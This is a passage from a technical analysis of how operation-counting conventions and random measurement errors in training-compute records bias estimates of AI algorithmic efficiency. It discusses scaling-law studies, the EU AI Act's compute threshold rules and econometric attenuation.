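The rate does change if the doubling applies only to the older models or only to the newer ones. Suppose two models reach the same performance T years apart, and one compute figure is off by a factor of m relative to the other. The estimate of g is then off by ln(m)/T. A factor of two changes the estimate by only 0.10 over seven years. Over one year, it changes the estimate by 0.69, enough to turn a true rate of 3× per year into 6× or 1.5×.

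Mixing conventions at random does less harm. If a multiply-add is counted as one operation in half the records of a large dataset and as two in the other half, with no relation to date or anything else, the effect is like a random error with a standard deviation of 0.35 in natural logs. That's about half the σ of a Confident record in Epoch AI's database.

Even a rule that everyone follows can distort a trend if it affects models differently. Suppose researchers always calculate compute from total parameters, and compare a dense model with an equally good mixture-of-experts model released three years later. If the later model has ten times as many total parameters as active ones, its recorded compute is ten times too high, and a true efficiency gain of 3× per year appears as 1.4×.

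### Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain

An early estimate of algorithmic progress shows how much these choices can matter. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared how much compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In the paper's version, this meant having the right label among the model's top five guesses 79.1% of the time. AlexNet needed 90 epochs, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 epochs and about half as many operations per image, so it used 44 times less compute in total.

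A 44× gain over seven years is 5.46 doublings, or one every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown report a doubling time of 16 months. If they had counted a multiply-add as two operations for one model and as a single operation for the other, the true gain would be 88× or 22×, and the doubling time would be 13 or 19 months, respectively.

Hernandez and Brown used THOP to count operations for most models, including AlexNet, but took EfficientNet's 0.39 billion operations per image from the paper that introduced it. The two figures therefore come from different sources, which could make them inconsistent, but both are counts of multiply-adds. The other counting tool gives 0.72 billion for AlexNet and 0.41 billion for EfficientNet-b0, close to the 0.77 and 0.39 billion that Hernandez and Brown used. With that tool's counts for both models, the gain would be about 40× and the doubling time 15.8 months,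 so the headline result still holds.

Their table of compute figures is less safe to copy from. The column heading gives the unit as teraflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^16 operations, so AlexNet's entry of 266.1 would mean 2.3 × 10^19 operations. But the formula below the table, which multiplies epochs, operations per image and images per epoch, gives 8.9 × 10^16. The entry is exactly three times that result if the unit is 10^15 operations. So the figures include the backward pass, the formula omits it, and the heading overstates the unit by a factor of 86. All the rows share these problems, so the 44× estimate is unaffected, but copying AlexNet's figure into another dataset could introduce a very large error.

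Estimated efficiency gains are also sensitive to choices other than counting rules. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30× instead of 44× if its developers had stopped there. Making the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) fall more smoothly often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four. Miscounting multiply-adds would distort the estimate about as much as either of these choices.

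Hernandez and Brown's result for machine translation is less reliable. They found that the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a model from three years earlier, to translate equally well, which is a doubling time of 6 months. The Seq2Seq figure comes from OpenAI's earlier study *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which counted additions and multiplications where possible and otherwise worked from chip time. The Transformer figure is Vaswani and colleagues' own hardware estimate for the smaller of their two models. Their estimate for the larger model was about 2.4 times the operation count. If the smaller model's figure is too high by the same factor and the Seq2Seq figure isn't, the gain would be nearly 150× and the doubling time about 5 months. Hernandez and Brown also found a 9× gain for the Transformer over GNMT, a Google translation model. Both compute figures in that comparison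 come from Vaswani and colleagues, so an error in the method is more likely to cancel.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a faster rate for ImageNet models, with a doubling time of about nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months). They don't state how they count a multiply-add, but they follow the procedure in Epoch AI's 2022 guide, which counts it as two operations. Their figure for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, is consistent with this. Counting 0.71 billion multiply-adds per image as two operations each, and tripling the total to include the backward pass, gives 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP over 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown's entry for the same model works out at 2.7 × 10^17.

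Different counting conventions can't explain the gap between the 9-month and 16-month doubling times, because each study compares models within its own dataset. Erdil and Besiroglu divide every compute figure by AlexNet's before fitting, so a factor common to all models cancels exactly. The gap is also too large to come from conventions, because a nine-month doubling time means a gain of almost 700× over seven years, about 15 times what Hernandez and Brown found. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference mainly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, which makes progress look slower.

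A smaller problem might remain in Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset. Epoch AI's documentation allows estimators to use a paper's own forward-pass figure and tells them to double it if it is given in multiply-adds, but that works only if the paper labels the figure correctly. Hernandez and Brown, for example, list EfficientNet's 0.39 billion multiply-adds as gigaflops. If Erdil and Besiroglu used such figures for newer models without doubling them and counted older models' operations by hand, they would underestimate the newer models' compute by half and overestimate the rate of progress.

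### The Kaplan–Hoffmann disagreement

The most thoroughly studied effect of a counting rule concerns how big a language model should be. For a given compute budget, developers can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) both looked for the size that gives the lowest loss, and both found that it grows as a power of compute:

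N_optimal ∝ C^a

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent a at 0.73, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 0.50, which means increasing both by a factor of 3.2. The difference was expensive because OpenAI and others relied on Kaplan's estimate when choosing the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of both N and C, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Pearce and Song tested whether this could explain the gap between the two results, mostly without training models. They rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of non-embedding parameters and compute, then used it to simulate 20 models across the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, from about 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. A power law fitted to these simulated models had an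 exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's re-estimated constants. When all parameters are counted, the underlying law gives exponents of 0.46 and 0.51, respectively.

The two counts differ most in very small models, where nearly all the parameters are embeddings and the total grows only as the cube root of the non-embedding count. Suppose the best model becomes 10 times as large in total and trains on 10 times as much data, as an exponent of 0.50 implies. Its non-embedding parameters then grow 1,000-fold and its non-embedding compute grows 1,000 × 10 = 10,000-fold, so the exponent based on non-embedding counts is log(1,000)/log(10,000) = 0.75. In large models the embeddings hardly matter and the two counts agree.

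Pearce and Song then trained five small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. For the same training runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing how they set the learning rate moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.58.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the question by experiment. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two collections of web text. They began by imitating Kaplan and colleagues' setup and then changed one thing at a time:

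| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the output layer out of their operation counts, which missed roughly 10% of the operations in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. They also used the same length of warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, for every model, and it was too long for the small ones.

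Counting the output layer accounts for 48% of the total change on the first dataset and 38% on the second, making it the largest single step on both. This step changes only how operations are counted. The shares might have been different if Porian and colleagues had made the changes in another order.

The studies disagree about how much of the gap is left to explain. Pearce and Song attribute almost all of it to parameter counting and small scale. The studies differ partly because Kaplan and colleagues published two exponents, 0.88 from their raw results and 0.73 after a correction for batch size (the amount of data processed between updates). Pearce and Song tried to reproduce 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started near 0.88. But when Porian and colleagues also reproduced the corrected figure, getting 0.72, they still needed both the counting error and the long warmup. Their experiments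 used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's and roughly matched the scale of the original study, so their explanation is more convincing.

They also noticed that two kinds of error happened to nearly cancel on a plot of loss against compute. The long warmup and poor tuning made the small models' losses too high, while the missing output layer made their compute too low. The curve from the reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues' setup therefore lay almost on top of the fully corrected one, and checking it alone would not have revealed the errors.

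The same counting rule affects the scaling exponent β, which efficiency estimates depend on. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.057. The Chinchilla law implies an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178, depending on whose constants are used, but this applies only to the part of the loss above the floor E. Pearce and Song roughly reproduced the low value, at 0.066 to 0.069, by using non-embedding counts, small models and an equation with no floor. The two exponents describe different quantities, so they are not interchangeable in an efficiency formula.

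Leaving out embeddings inflates the estimated efficiency rate. It understates the compute used for small models and barely changes the figure for large ones, which stretches the scale of log compute. If the scale stretches by a factor k, the regression gives β/k instead of β, and since g = δ/β, the estimated rate is k times too high. By Pearce and Song's formula, and assuming that data grows in proportion to total parameters, k is about 1.08 for models between 10 million and 1 billion non-embedding parameters and about 1.005 between 1 billion and 100 billion. The bias is therefore tiny for recent models and modest for older ones.

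Mixing the two definitions could do more harm than using either one consistently. Pearce and Song list seven scaling studies that exclude embeddings and three that include them, and recommend that everyone report total parameters and total compute.

### The European Commission's rules

Regulators also need a counting rule, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) explains how to calculate training compute in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers, the companies that put models on the market, may use either the hardware method or an operation count. For dense transformers, the Commission suggests the 6ND rule with total parameters.

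Under the annex, operations count equally whatever their precision, and providers needn't include recomputed operations. The Commission's general principle is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with special rules for synthetic data and teacher models.

Providers must believe that their estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A report of 10^25 FLOP would mean a true value between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25. This margin is far tighter than Epoch AI's Confident grade, which allows a factor of three either way. Using the H100's sparse peak speed would exceed the limit, because the true compute would be half the reported figure. So would assuming a utilisation of 50% when the real rate was 30%. The Commission assumes 50% in both of its hardware examples, which is fine for illustration, but a provider near the threshold would need to measure its actual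 utilisation.

The Commission doesn't specify whether peak speed should include sparsity, although its H100 example uses the dense figure of 989 trillion operations per second. Its hardware formula also uses "GPU utilisation" without further definition. If that includes time spent on recomputation, the hardware method counts operations that the annex lets providers leave out, and the result can be a third higher than an operation count. The excess would be 25% of the reported figure, which is still within the margin.

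One footnote appears to contain a mistake. It restricts 6ND to large models, so that attention between tokens is negligible, and defines a model as large if it has significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 128,000 tokens, one-twelfth is about 10,700, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The footnote should compare one-twelfth of the context length with the model's width instead, as the ratio n/12d shows. As written, its definition includes models for which 6ND omits most of the computation.

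*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the need for standardised methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures. The guidelines are a step towards a standard, but they have so far done little to improve historical datasets. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, but the annex doesn't require them to publish any of this.

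## How random errors in compute bias the estimated rate

Random errors in recorded compute make algorithms seem to improve faster than they really do, and a larger dataset doesn't remove this bias. Compute is an explanatory variable in the regression, and random error in an explanatory variable pulls its coefficient towards zero. Here that coefficient is the scaling exponent β. The efficiency rate is g = δ/β, so an estimate of β that is too low gives a g that is too high.

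Statisticians have known about this effect since the 1880s. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls it the iron law of econometrics, because estimates tend to come out smaller than expected. No published study seems to have applied it to AI efficiency. The closest discussion is in Scher's analysis for MIRI, which warns that noisy compute figures can make the wrong models look cheapest at their capability level, but that is a different problem. The derivation below applies a textbook result to the simple regression of performance on compute and date:

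y = a + βx + δt + e

### The effect on the scaling exponent

Let x be a model's true log compute and w the recorded value. The error is classical if

w = x + u

where u averages zero, has variance σ², and has nothing to do with the model's true compute, date or performance. A typing mistake or a wrong second-hand report of the number of chips could cause such an error.

True compute has its own variation. It rises along a trend of γ per year, and each model lies some distance v above or below that trend:

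x = c + γt + v

Let V be the variance of these distances. The regression estimates β from these distances alone, because the date already accounts for anything that changes steadily over time.

With errors in the records, a model's apparent distance from the trend is v + u, which has variance V + σ². Only v affects performance, so the covariance between performance and apparent distance is βV. The slope is this covariance divided by the variance of the apparent distance:

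estimated β = βV / (V + σ²) = λβ

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation" and the factor λ = V/(V + σ²) the "reliability ratio". In their course on measurement error, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) simulate a case where the true values and the errors have equal variance, so λ is 0.5 and the fitted slope tends towards half its true value.

V excludes the growth of compute over time, which makes attenuation worse. Suppose the models' dates have a standard deviation of two years, compute grows 4.5× per year, and compute varies around this trend with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The trend alone then gives compute a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude. If the regression could use both sources of variation, an error of 0.61 orders of magnitude (Epoch AI's Likely grade) would give a λ of 0.88. Including the date in the equation leaves only the variation around the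 trend, which lowers λ to 0.73. As Carroll and Ruppert put it, "collinearity accentuates attenuation". Economists have the same problem with data that follow the same firms or people over time. When they remove the stable differences between firms, measurement errors make up more of the remaining variation, according to *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*.

Random errors in performance are less harmful because they become part of the residual e, which makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, as Hausman explains. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) makes the same point about machine-learning models trained on noisy inputs. This is reassuring for the 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who list many inconsistencies in how researchers measure perplexity. For example, moving through the test text in larger steps can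 raise perplexity by around 10%, about as much as a year of algorithmic progress lowers it. Such differences add noise but no bias if they are unrelated to compute and date. But if test methods became more favourable over time, the estimated rate would be too high.

### The effect on the efficiency rate

Attenuation also changes the date coefficient, δ. Performance rises by βγ + δ per year in total, and errors unrelated to the date leave that total unchanged. If the regression attributes less of the rise to compute, it has to attribute more to the date:

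estimated δ = δ + (1 − λ)βγ

Carroll and Ruppert give this formula for any accurately measured variable that is correlated with a mismeasured one. Dividing by the estimated exponent, λβ, gives the estimated efficiency rate:

estimated g = (g + γ)/λ − γ

or, more simply,

estimated g + γ = (g + γ)/λ

Suppose β is 0.20, efficiency improves 3× per year and compute grows 4.5× per year. Performance rises by 0.52 units per year, of which 0.30 comes from compute and 0.22 from better algorithms. With a λ of 0.73, the estimate of β falls to 0.146. The regression then attributes 0.22 units to compute and 0.30 to the date, reversing the true shares. The estimated efficiency improvement is about 7.9× per year, compared with the true 3×.

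Much of this bias comes from the rapid growth of compute. If compute hadn't grown, the same errors would have raised the estimated rate from 3× per year to only 4.5× per year.

Errors can even produce apparent progress when there is none. With a true g of zero, compute growth of 4.5× per year and a λ of 0.73, the regression would estimate an efficiency gain of 1.75× per year. A test of whether the date matters would therefore be invalid, though a test of whether compute matters would still be valid, because λβ is zero only when β is zero.

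Economists have a similar problem when they measure productivity. They regress firms' output on inputs such as capital and labour, and treat the unexplained output as productivity. Firms' capital is hard to measure, so its coefficient tends to be too low. *Production Function Estimation with Measurement Error in Inputs* describes a correction based on firms' investment spending. For manufacturers in India and Slovenia, the corrected capital coefficients were on average twice as large, which is what a λ of about 0.5 would produce.

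### How large the bias can be

The illustrative table below assumes a true efficiency gain of 3× per year, compute growth of 4.5× per year and purely classical error. The three error sizes are the standard deviations for Epoch AI's Confident, Likely and Speculative grades, in orders of magnitude.

| True spread around the trend (orders of magnitude) | Estimate with error of 0.29 | Estimate with error of 0.61 | Estimate with error of 0.91 |
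|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.2× | 140× | 17,000× |
| 1 | 3.7× | 7.9× | 26× |
| 2 | 3.2× | 3.8× | 5.1× |

When the true spread is one order of magnitude, Confident errors barely bias the estimate, but Likely errors more than double it. When the spread is half an order of magnitude, even Confident errors raise it from 3× to 7×. The estimates of 140× and 17,000× are too implausible to publish, but they show how quickly the method fails once the errors are larger than the real variation.

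Training compute varies fairly widely in the 2024 language-model sample. Ho and colleagues put the 10th and 90th percentiles at 3.6 × 10^17 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which implies a standard deviation of 1.75 orders of magnitude if log compute is roughly normally distributed. Removing a trend of 4.5× per year, again assuming a two-year standard deviation in dates, would leave about 1.2 orders of magnitude, including any errors. Because this spread is still fairly wide and most of the models have published details, the bias from random error is probably modest.

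Samples of frontier models are much more vulnerable to this bias. The models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest training runs range from 10^25 to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if they were spread evenly over that range on a log scale, the standard deviation would be only 0.49 orders of magnitude, before removing any trend. Most of their compute figures are also imprecise, so a regression on these models alone would combine large errors with little real variation in compute.

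For the same reason, a λ calculated for one dataset may be wrong for another. Carroll and Ruppert compare two nutrition studies that used the same questionnaire, one covering nurses in the Boston area and the other covering a national sample. The error variance was almost the same in both, but people's true diets varied more in the national sample. Their figures imply a λ of about 0.53 for the nurses and 0.74 for the national sample.

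A few inaccurate records can bias the estimate considerably, because the formula depends on the average error variance. Suppose four-fifths of the compute figures are exact, one-fifth have errors of the Speculative size, and the true spread is one order of magnitude. The estimate would be 4.6× per year instead of 3×.

Collecting more records of the same quality doesn't remove the bias. In simulations for *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), attenuation persisted at every sample size. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Resampling the data to get a confidence interval, as Ho and colleagues did, doesn't correct it either, because every resample contains the same kind of errors.

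A close fit does not show that the errors are small. Ho and colleagues' equation explains about 91% of the variation in held-out models' performance (its R²). But Hausman points out that the relevant R² is the one left after accounting for the other explanatory variables, which can be much lower. When performance and compute both rise over time, even an equation with a badly attenuated β can fit well.

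### Errors from assuming typical values

When the utilisation of a training run is unknown, estimators often assume a typical value such as 40%. This produces a Berkson error, in which the true value scatters around the recorded one:

x = w + b

Here b averages zero and is unrelated to the recorded compute or the date. Substituting w + b for x in the regression gives

y = a + βw + δt + (e + βb)

The coefficients on w and t are still β and δ. The error only adds to the residual, so the estimates become less precise but stay unbiased. If the typical value is wrong by the same factor for every model, only the constant a changes.

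Suppose two training runs used the same number of chip-hours on the same chips, but one achieved 25% utilisation and the other 56%. Someone who assumes 40% utilisation for both will record the same compute for each. Recorded compute therefore varies less than true compute, whereas classical error would make it vary more. This kind of error does not bias the estimated rate only if actual utilisation is unrelated to the size or date of the run. If larger runs tend to have lower utilisation, for example, the estimate is biased.

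Radiation researchers make the same distinction. They often can't measure each person's dose, so they assign one typical value to everyone in a group, such as the workers in one job or the residents of one area. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes this as the usual source of Berkson error. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* confirms that Berkson error leaves a linear relation between dose and disease unbiased, though it makes a real effect harder to detect.

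A compute database is likely to contain both kinds of error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a similar mix in a study of radon exposure, where some people had individual measurements, which contained classical errors, and the others were assigned the average for their area. For AI models, suppose the errors have the Likely size and the true spread is one order of magnitude. If all the errors are classical, a true rate of 3× per year appears as 7.9×. If half the records have classical errors and half have Berkson errors, it appears as 5.4×. If all the errors are Berkson, the estimate is correct.

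Epoch AI's confidence grades give the size of the error but don't distinguish between these types. A record could be graded "Likely" because the estimator assumed a typical value for something the developer didn't report, or because a reported number may be wrong.

A 90% interval around the recorded value, taken literally, describes where the true value lies given the record, which fits a Berkson error. The errors would be close to Berkson if the people estimating compute adjusted every figure for what was normal at the time. Epoch AI sometimes does this, as it did for Inflection-2.5. But multiplying a rumoured number of chips by a rumoured training time involves no such adjustment, and mistakes in those numbers are closer to classical errors. Carroll and Ruppert warn that the two types can be hard to tell apart in practice and that some errors are a mixture of both.

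Errors in compute inferred from benchmark scores are different because they depend on the model's performance. A model with unusually good algorithms scores well, so the method overestimates its compute. If every compute figure came from a single curve of score against compute, the recorded compute would predict performance perfectly, the date would add nothing, and the estimated efficiency gain would be zero. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that, in general, errors that depend on the outcome can bias a coefficient in either direction.

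### Errors and developers' choices

The bias from classical error is a special case of the theorem behind Whitfill's argument about how developers choose their amount of data. Written for compute instead of data, his formula is

bias in g = −(g + γ) · K / (W + K)

W is the variance of recorded log compute around its trend. K is the covariance between recorded log compute and the part of algorithm quality that the date doesn't capture.

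A model with overstated compute performs worse than its record would suggest, just as if it had poor algorithms. In the formula, the error u therefore acts as a hidden quality of −u. For classical error, K is −σ² and W is V + σ², so the bias is

(g + γ) · σ²/V

This is the same as the bias derived above. For Berkson error, the hidden quality is b, which is unrelated to recorded compute, so K is zero and there is no bias.

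In Whitfill's setting, K could be positive or negative. Companies with the most data may also have the best algorithms, because good data engineering and good algorithm research tend to go together. But a company with much better algorithms may need less data to stay ahead. Whitfill gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic can beat xAI with a modest amount of data and so has no reason to use more.

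In Whitfill's simulations, a correlation of −0.5 between data and hidden algorithm quality turned a true rate of 45% per year into an estimate of 93%. The formula gives the same bias for classical error with a λ of about 0.75. Whitfill advises against taking the exact simulation results too seriously, and they depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which he had to assume.

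Classical error and developers' choices can also offset each other. Let C be the covariance between true log compute and hidden algorithm quality. The combined result is

estimated g + γ = (g + γ) · (V + σ²)/(V + C)

The two biases cancel when C equals σ². With Likely errors and a true spread of one order of magnitude, this would happen if developers that used ten times the usual compute for the date also had algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. This is plausible because the richest companies can also afford the most research. The published rates could therefore be too low, even though random error on its own always pushes the estimated rate up.

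### The gap between fitted and experimental exponents

The 2024 language-model study has a fitted data exponent of 0.040 in the preprint and 0.030 in the conference version, whereas experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The gap initially looks like severe attenuation, and random error alone would explain it if λ were about 0.1.

That would require errors with nine times the variance of the true values around their trend. Carroll and Ruppert discuss a health survey that asked people to recall what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, a notoriously unreliable way to measure usual diet. Even for that survey, the figures imply a λ of about 0.21. Many early language models were trained only on a benchmark's own training text, and the size of that text is public.

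The yearly totals are also a problem, because random error moves some of the estimated improvement from data to the date but doesn't change the total. Suppose that training data doubled every year. In Whitfill's simplified equation, which has only a data term, an exponent of 0.37 would mean that this growth alone lowered the log of the loss by 0.37 × 0.69 = 0.26 per year. The fitted coefficients in Ho and colleagues' preprint imply a total fall of only 0.040 × 0.69 + 0.036 = 0.064 per year. Unless algorithms were getting worse, the true exponent in this equation can't have been more than about 0.09.

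The same limit applies to selection bias, because the bias Whitfill describes also leaves the yearly total unchanged. He suggests that the published rate could be nine times too high, but he corrects only β and holds δ fixed, although by his own theorem δ would change too.

Something must therefore have reduced both coefficients, and the missing floor E is a good candidate. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove. If that part is a quarter of the total, the total loss responds to data with an exponent of about 0.09. Better algorithms act on the same part of the loss, so leaving out the floor reduces δ and β in roughly the same proportion, and the efficiency rate, δ/β, hardly changes.

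Ho and colleagues doubted this explanation because adding a floor to their equation made little difference. The data exponent went from 0.030 to 0.028, and the doubling time from 6.1 to 5.4 months. But the fitted floor was zero for WikiText-103 and only about 0.2 for Penn Treebank. With a floor of zero, the new equation is the same as the old one, so the exponents should be similar. Real text is partly unpredictable, so the true floor is above zero. Fixing the floor at a value from controlled experiments would be a better test.

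The fitted equation implies that loss falls roughly as the 1/20th power of compute. Ho and colleagues compare this with exponents of about 0.3 from Hoffmann and 0.048 from Kaplan. They explain the gap by saying that most of the sample lies in a range of compute where the two scaling laws have similar slopes. But there is almost no gap to explain if the comparison is with Kaplan's figure. That comparison is fairer because Kaplan's experiments also held the algorithm fixed and his equation also has no floor.

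The low exponents are therefore weak evidence of random error. But they don't rule out a moderate amount, because a λ of 0.7 or 0.8 would be hard to notice given how much the experimental exponents vary.

### The compute-only model

Ho and colleagues also tried an equation that uses total compute instead of separate parameter and data terms. The fitted exponent was 0.004, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.012, and the estimated doubling time for efficiency was one to five months, equivalent to between about 4,100× and 5.3× per year. Severe attenuation would produce this combination of a tiny exponent and very fast progress, but they attributed it to the form of the equation and left the equation out of their main analysis.

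One of their reasons is that the equation ignores the balance between parameters and data. It predicts that a model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens would perform as well as one with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. No one trains models that unbalanced, but the ratio of parameters to tokens in their sample varies by more than five orders of magnitude.

The other reason is that loss falls at different rates in the two equations as models grow. If N and D increase together, the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α) in the two-term equation, where α is the scaling exponent of both terms. In the compute-only equation it falls as N^(−2α), because compute grows with the square of N. Ho and colleagues correctly argue that this mismatch pushes the fitted exponent down. But halving the exponent is enough to make the two curves match, and the fitted value is about one-twelfth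 of the 1/20 that their main equation implies.

The imbalance between parameters (N) and data (D) is the more convincing explanation, and it works much like measurement error. Extra compute spent on a badly balanced model improves performance very little, so total compute is a noisy measure of useful compute even when every N and D is correct.

Mistakes in the records probably matter less here. Both equations use the same N and D for the same models, so mistakes large enough to reduce one exponent to 0.004 should have badly distorted the other equation too. The compute-only equation made worse predictions for held-out models, with a mean squared error of 0.055 compared with about 0.048 for the main equation. Two equations that assumed no algorithmic progress did even worse.

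In the 2025 benchmark study by Ho, Denain and colleagues, a regression on compute and date gave an efficiency gain of 20× per year, but the estimate was 6× when β came from Meta's LLaMA families. Meta published enough information to calculate those models' compute fairly accurately, so attenuation should have little effect on that β. With compute growth of 4.4× per year, a λ of 0.73 would turn 6× into 20×, and this is also the λ for Likely errors when the true spread is one order of magnitude. The match could easily be a coincidence, since both estimates are very uncertain. But random error would produce a difference in this direction, and errors of an ordinary size would be enough to explain it.

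## Errors in parameter and token counts

When compute is the only input with random errors, the estimated scaling exponent is biased downward and the estimated efficiency rate upward. These directions aren't guaranteed for the main language-model estimate, because its equation takes parameters (N) and training tokens (D) as separate inputs, and an error in one can change the coefficient of the other.

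In *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, Abel (2018) shows that when more than one variable has errors, the error in each variable weakens that variable's own coefficient and shifts weight onto any variables correlated with it.

### A two-input example

Let n and d be the natural logs of N and D. The simplest regression with both is

y = a + β_N n + β_D d + δt + e

Suppose that, around their time trends, n and d vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.8, because developers of bigger models tend to use more data. Suppose also that the recorded n is exact, while the recorded d has a classical error with half the variance of d itself. The estimates then tend towards

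estimated β_D = 0.42 β_D

estimated β_N = β_N + 0.47 β_D

The estimated coefficient on token count falls by more than half. The coefficient on parameter count rises by most of that amount, because a model's size is a good predictor of how much data it was actually trained on. The regression would produce a positive coefficient on parameter count even if parameters had no effect on performance.

If both inputs have errors, let ρ be the correlation and let s_N and s_D be the error variances as fractions of the true variances. Then

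estimated β_N = [(1 + s_D − ρ²)β_N + ρ s_D β_D] / [(1 + s_N)(1 + s_D) − ρ²]

and swapping N and D gives the formula for β_D. The table below uses a correlation of 0.8 and true exponents of 0.05. The last column assumes a true efficiency gain of 3× per year and compute growth of 4.5× per year, split evenly between parameters and data.

| s_N | s_D | Estimated β_N | Estimated β_D | Estimated efficiency gain per year |
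|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 3.0× |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.021 | 3.5× |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.027 | 4.1× |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 6.2× |

When s_N is 0.1 and s_D is 0.5, the estimated parameter exponent is too high despite the errors in N. This happens whenever ρ s_D β_D is larger than s_N(1 + s_D)β_N, because errors in D then raise the estimate by more than errors in N lower it.

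The efficiency rate is too high in every row with errors, but those rows assume that n and d vary by the same amount. Without that assumption, random errors can make progress look too slow. If d has twice the standard deviation of n, and only d has errors, whose variance is again half that of d, then a given difference in n goes with a larger difference in d. The estimated exponent on N therefore rises by more than the exponent on D falls. The estimates become 0.097 and 0.021, which add up to more than the true 0.10, and a true gain of 3× per year appears as 2×.

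The errors may also be correlated, which these formulas don't allow for. For example, if someone calculates D by dividing a compute figure by 6N, an N that is too high produces a D that is too low.

Leaving out one of the inputs doesn't solve the problem. *Biases in estimates of air pollution impacts* (2023) describes the same dilemma for researchers who study several pollutants. If they include only one, its coefficient absorbs some of the effects of the others, but including noisy measures of them all makes the direction of the bias hard to predict.

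### Which errors in N matter

The parameter counts reported in the Chinchilla study are ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of the study's 50 models from their published layer dimensions. The standard formula gave a different count from the reported one for every model, with an average difference of 7.4% and a maximum of 15.2%. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four matched the reported counts for 44 of the 50 models.

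These differences barely affected the fitted scaling law, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried larger distortions:

- Multiplying every count by the same constant left the parameter exponent almost unchanged.
- Adding a constant to every count, from about −40 million to +40 million, moved the exponent from 0.20 to 0.48. The smallest model has only 42 million parameters, so this changes small models far more than large ones.
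- Stretching the log scale of N by a factor s divided the exponent by s.
- Random errors lowered the exponent and made all the estimates less certain.

Adding a constant or stretching the scale produced no clear trend in the data exponent. That is reassuring, but the Chinchilla team chose the size and token count of each run, so the experiment had good independent variation in both. A historical dataset contains only the combinations that developers happened to train.

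### How Ho and colleagues filled the gaps

For their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues used the parameter count from each model's paper when it gave one. If a paper gave no count but followed a known state-of-the-art model, they used that model's count. Otherwise they looked for a figure in other papers or, for some older recurrent networks, calculated one from the number and size of the hidden layers. They don't say how many counts they obtained in these other ways.

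Copying the parameter or token count of a similar model produces an error close to a Berkson error, which does little harm, while copying a wrong figure from another paper produces one closer to a classical error.

For D, they recorded the number of tokens in the training dataset, including any data used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). They also recorded epochs, the number of passes over that data. When a paper didn't report epochs, they tried to calculate them:

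epochs = context length × batch size × training steps / tokens in the dataset

For example, a model that trains for 100,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences, each 512 tokens long, processes 3.3 billion tokens. If its dataset has 103 million tokens, that is 32 epochs.

For some models, including GPT-Neo and Pythia, developers report the number of tokens processed during training instead of dataset size. Ho and colleagues adjusted for this because D would otherwise have included repeated text for these models but not for others.

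Around 100 models still had no epoch count. For some of their tests, Ho and colleagues assumed that these models had trained for one epoch. Their records don't allow values below one, so any error from this assumption is an underestimate rather than random.

### Three definitions of training data

If a model reads the same million tokens 500 times, D could reasonably be 1 million or 500 million. It could also be something in between, because repeated text teaches a model less each time. Ho and colleagues tested all three definitions:

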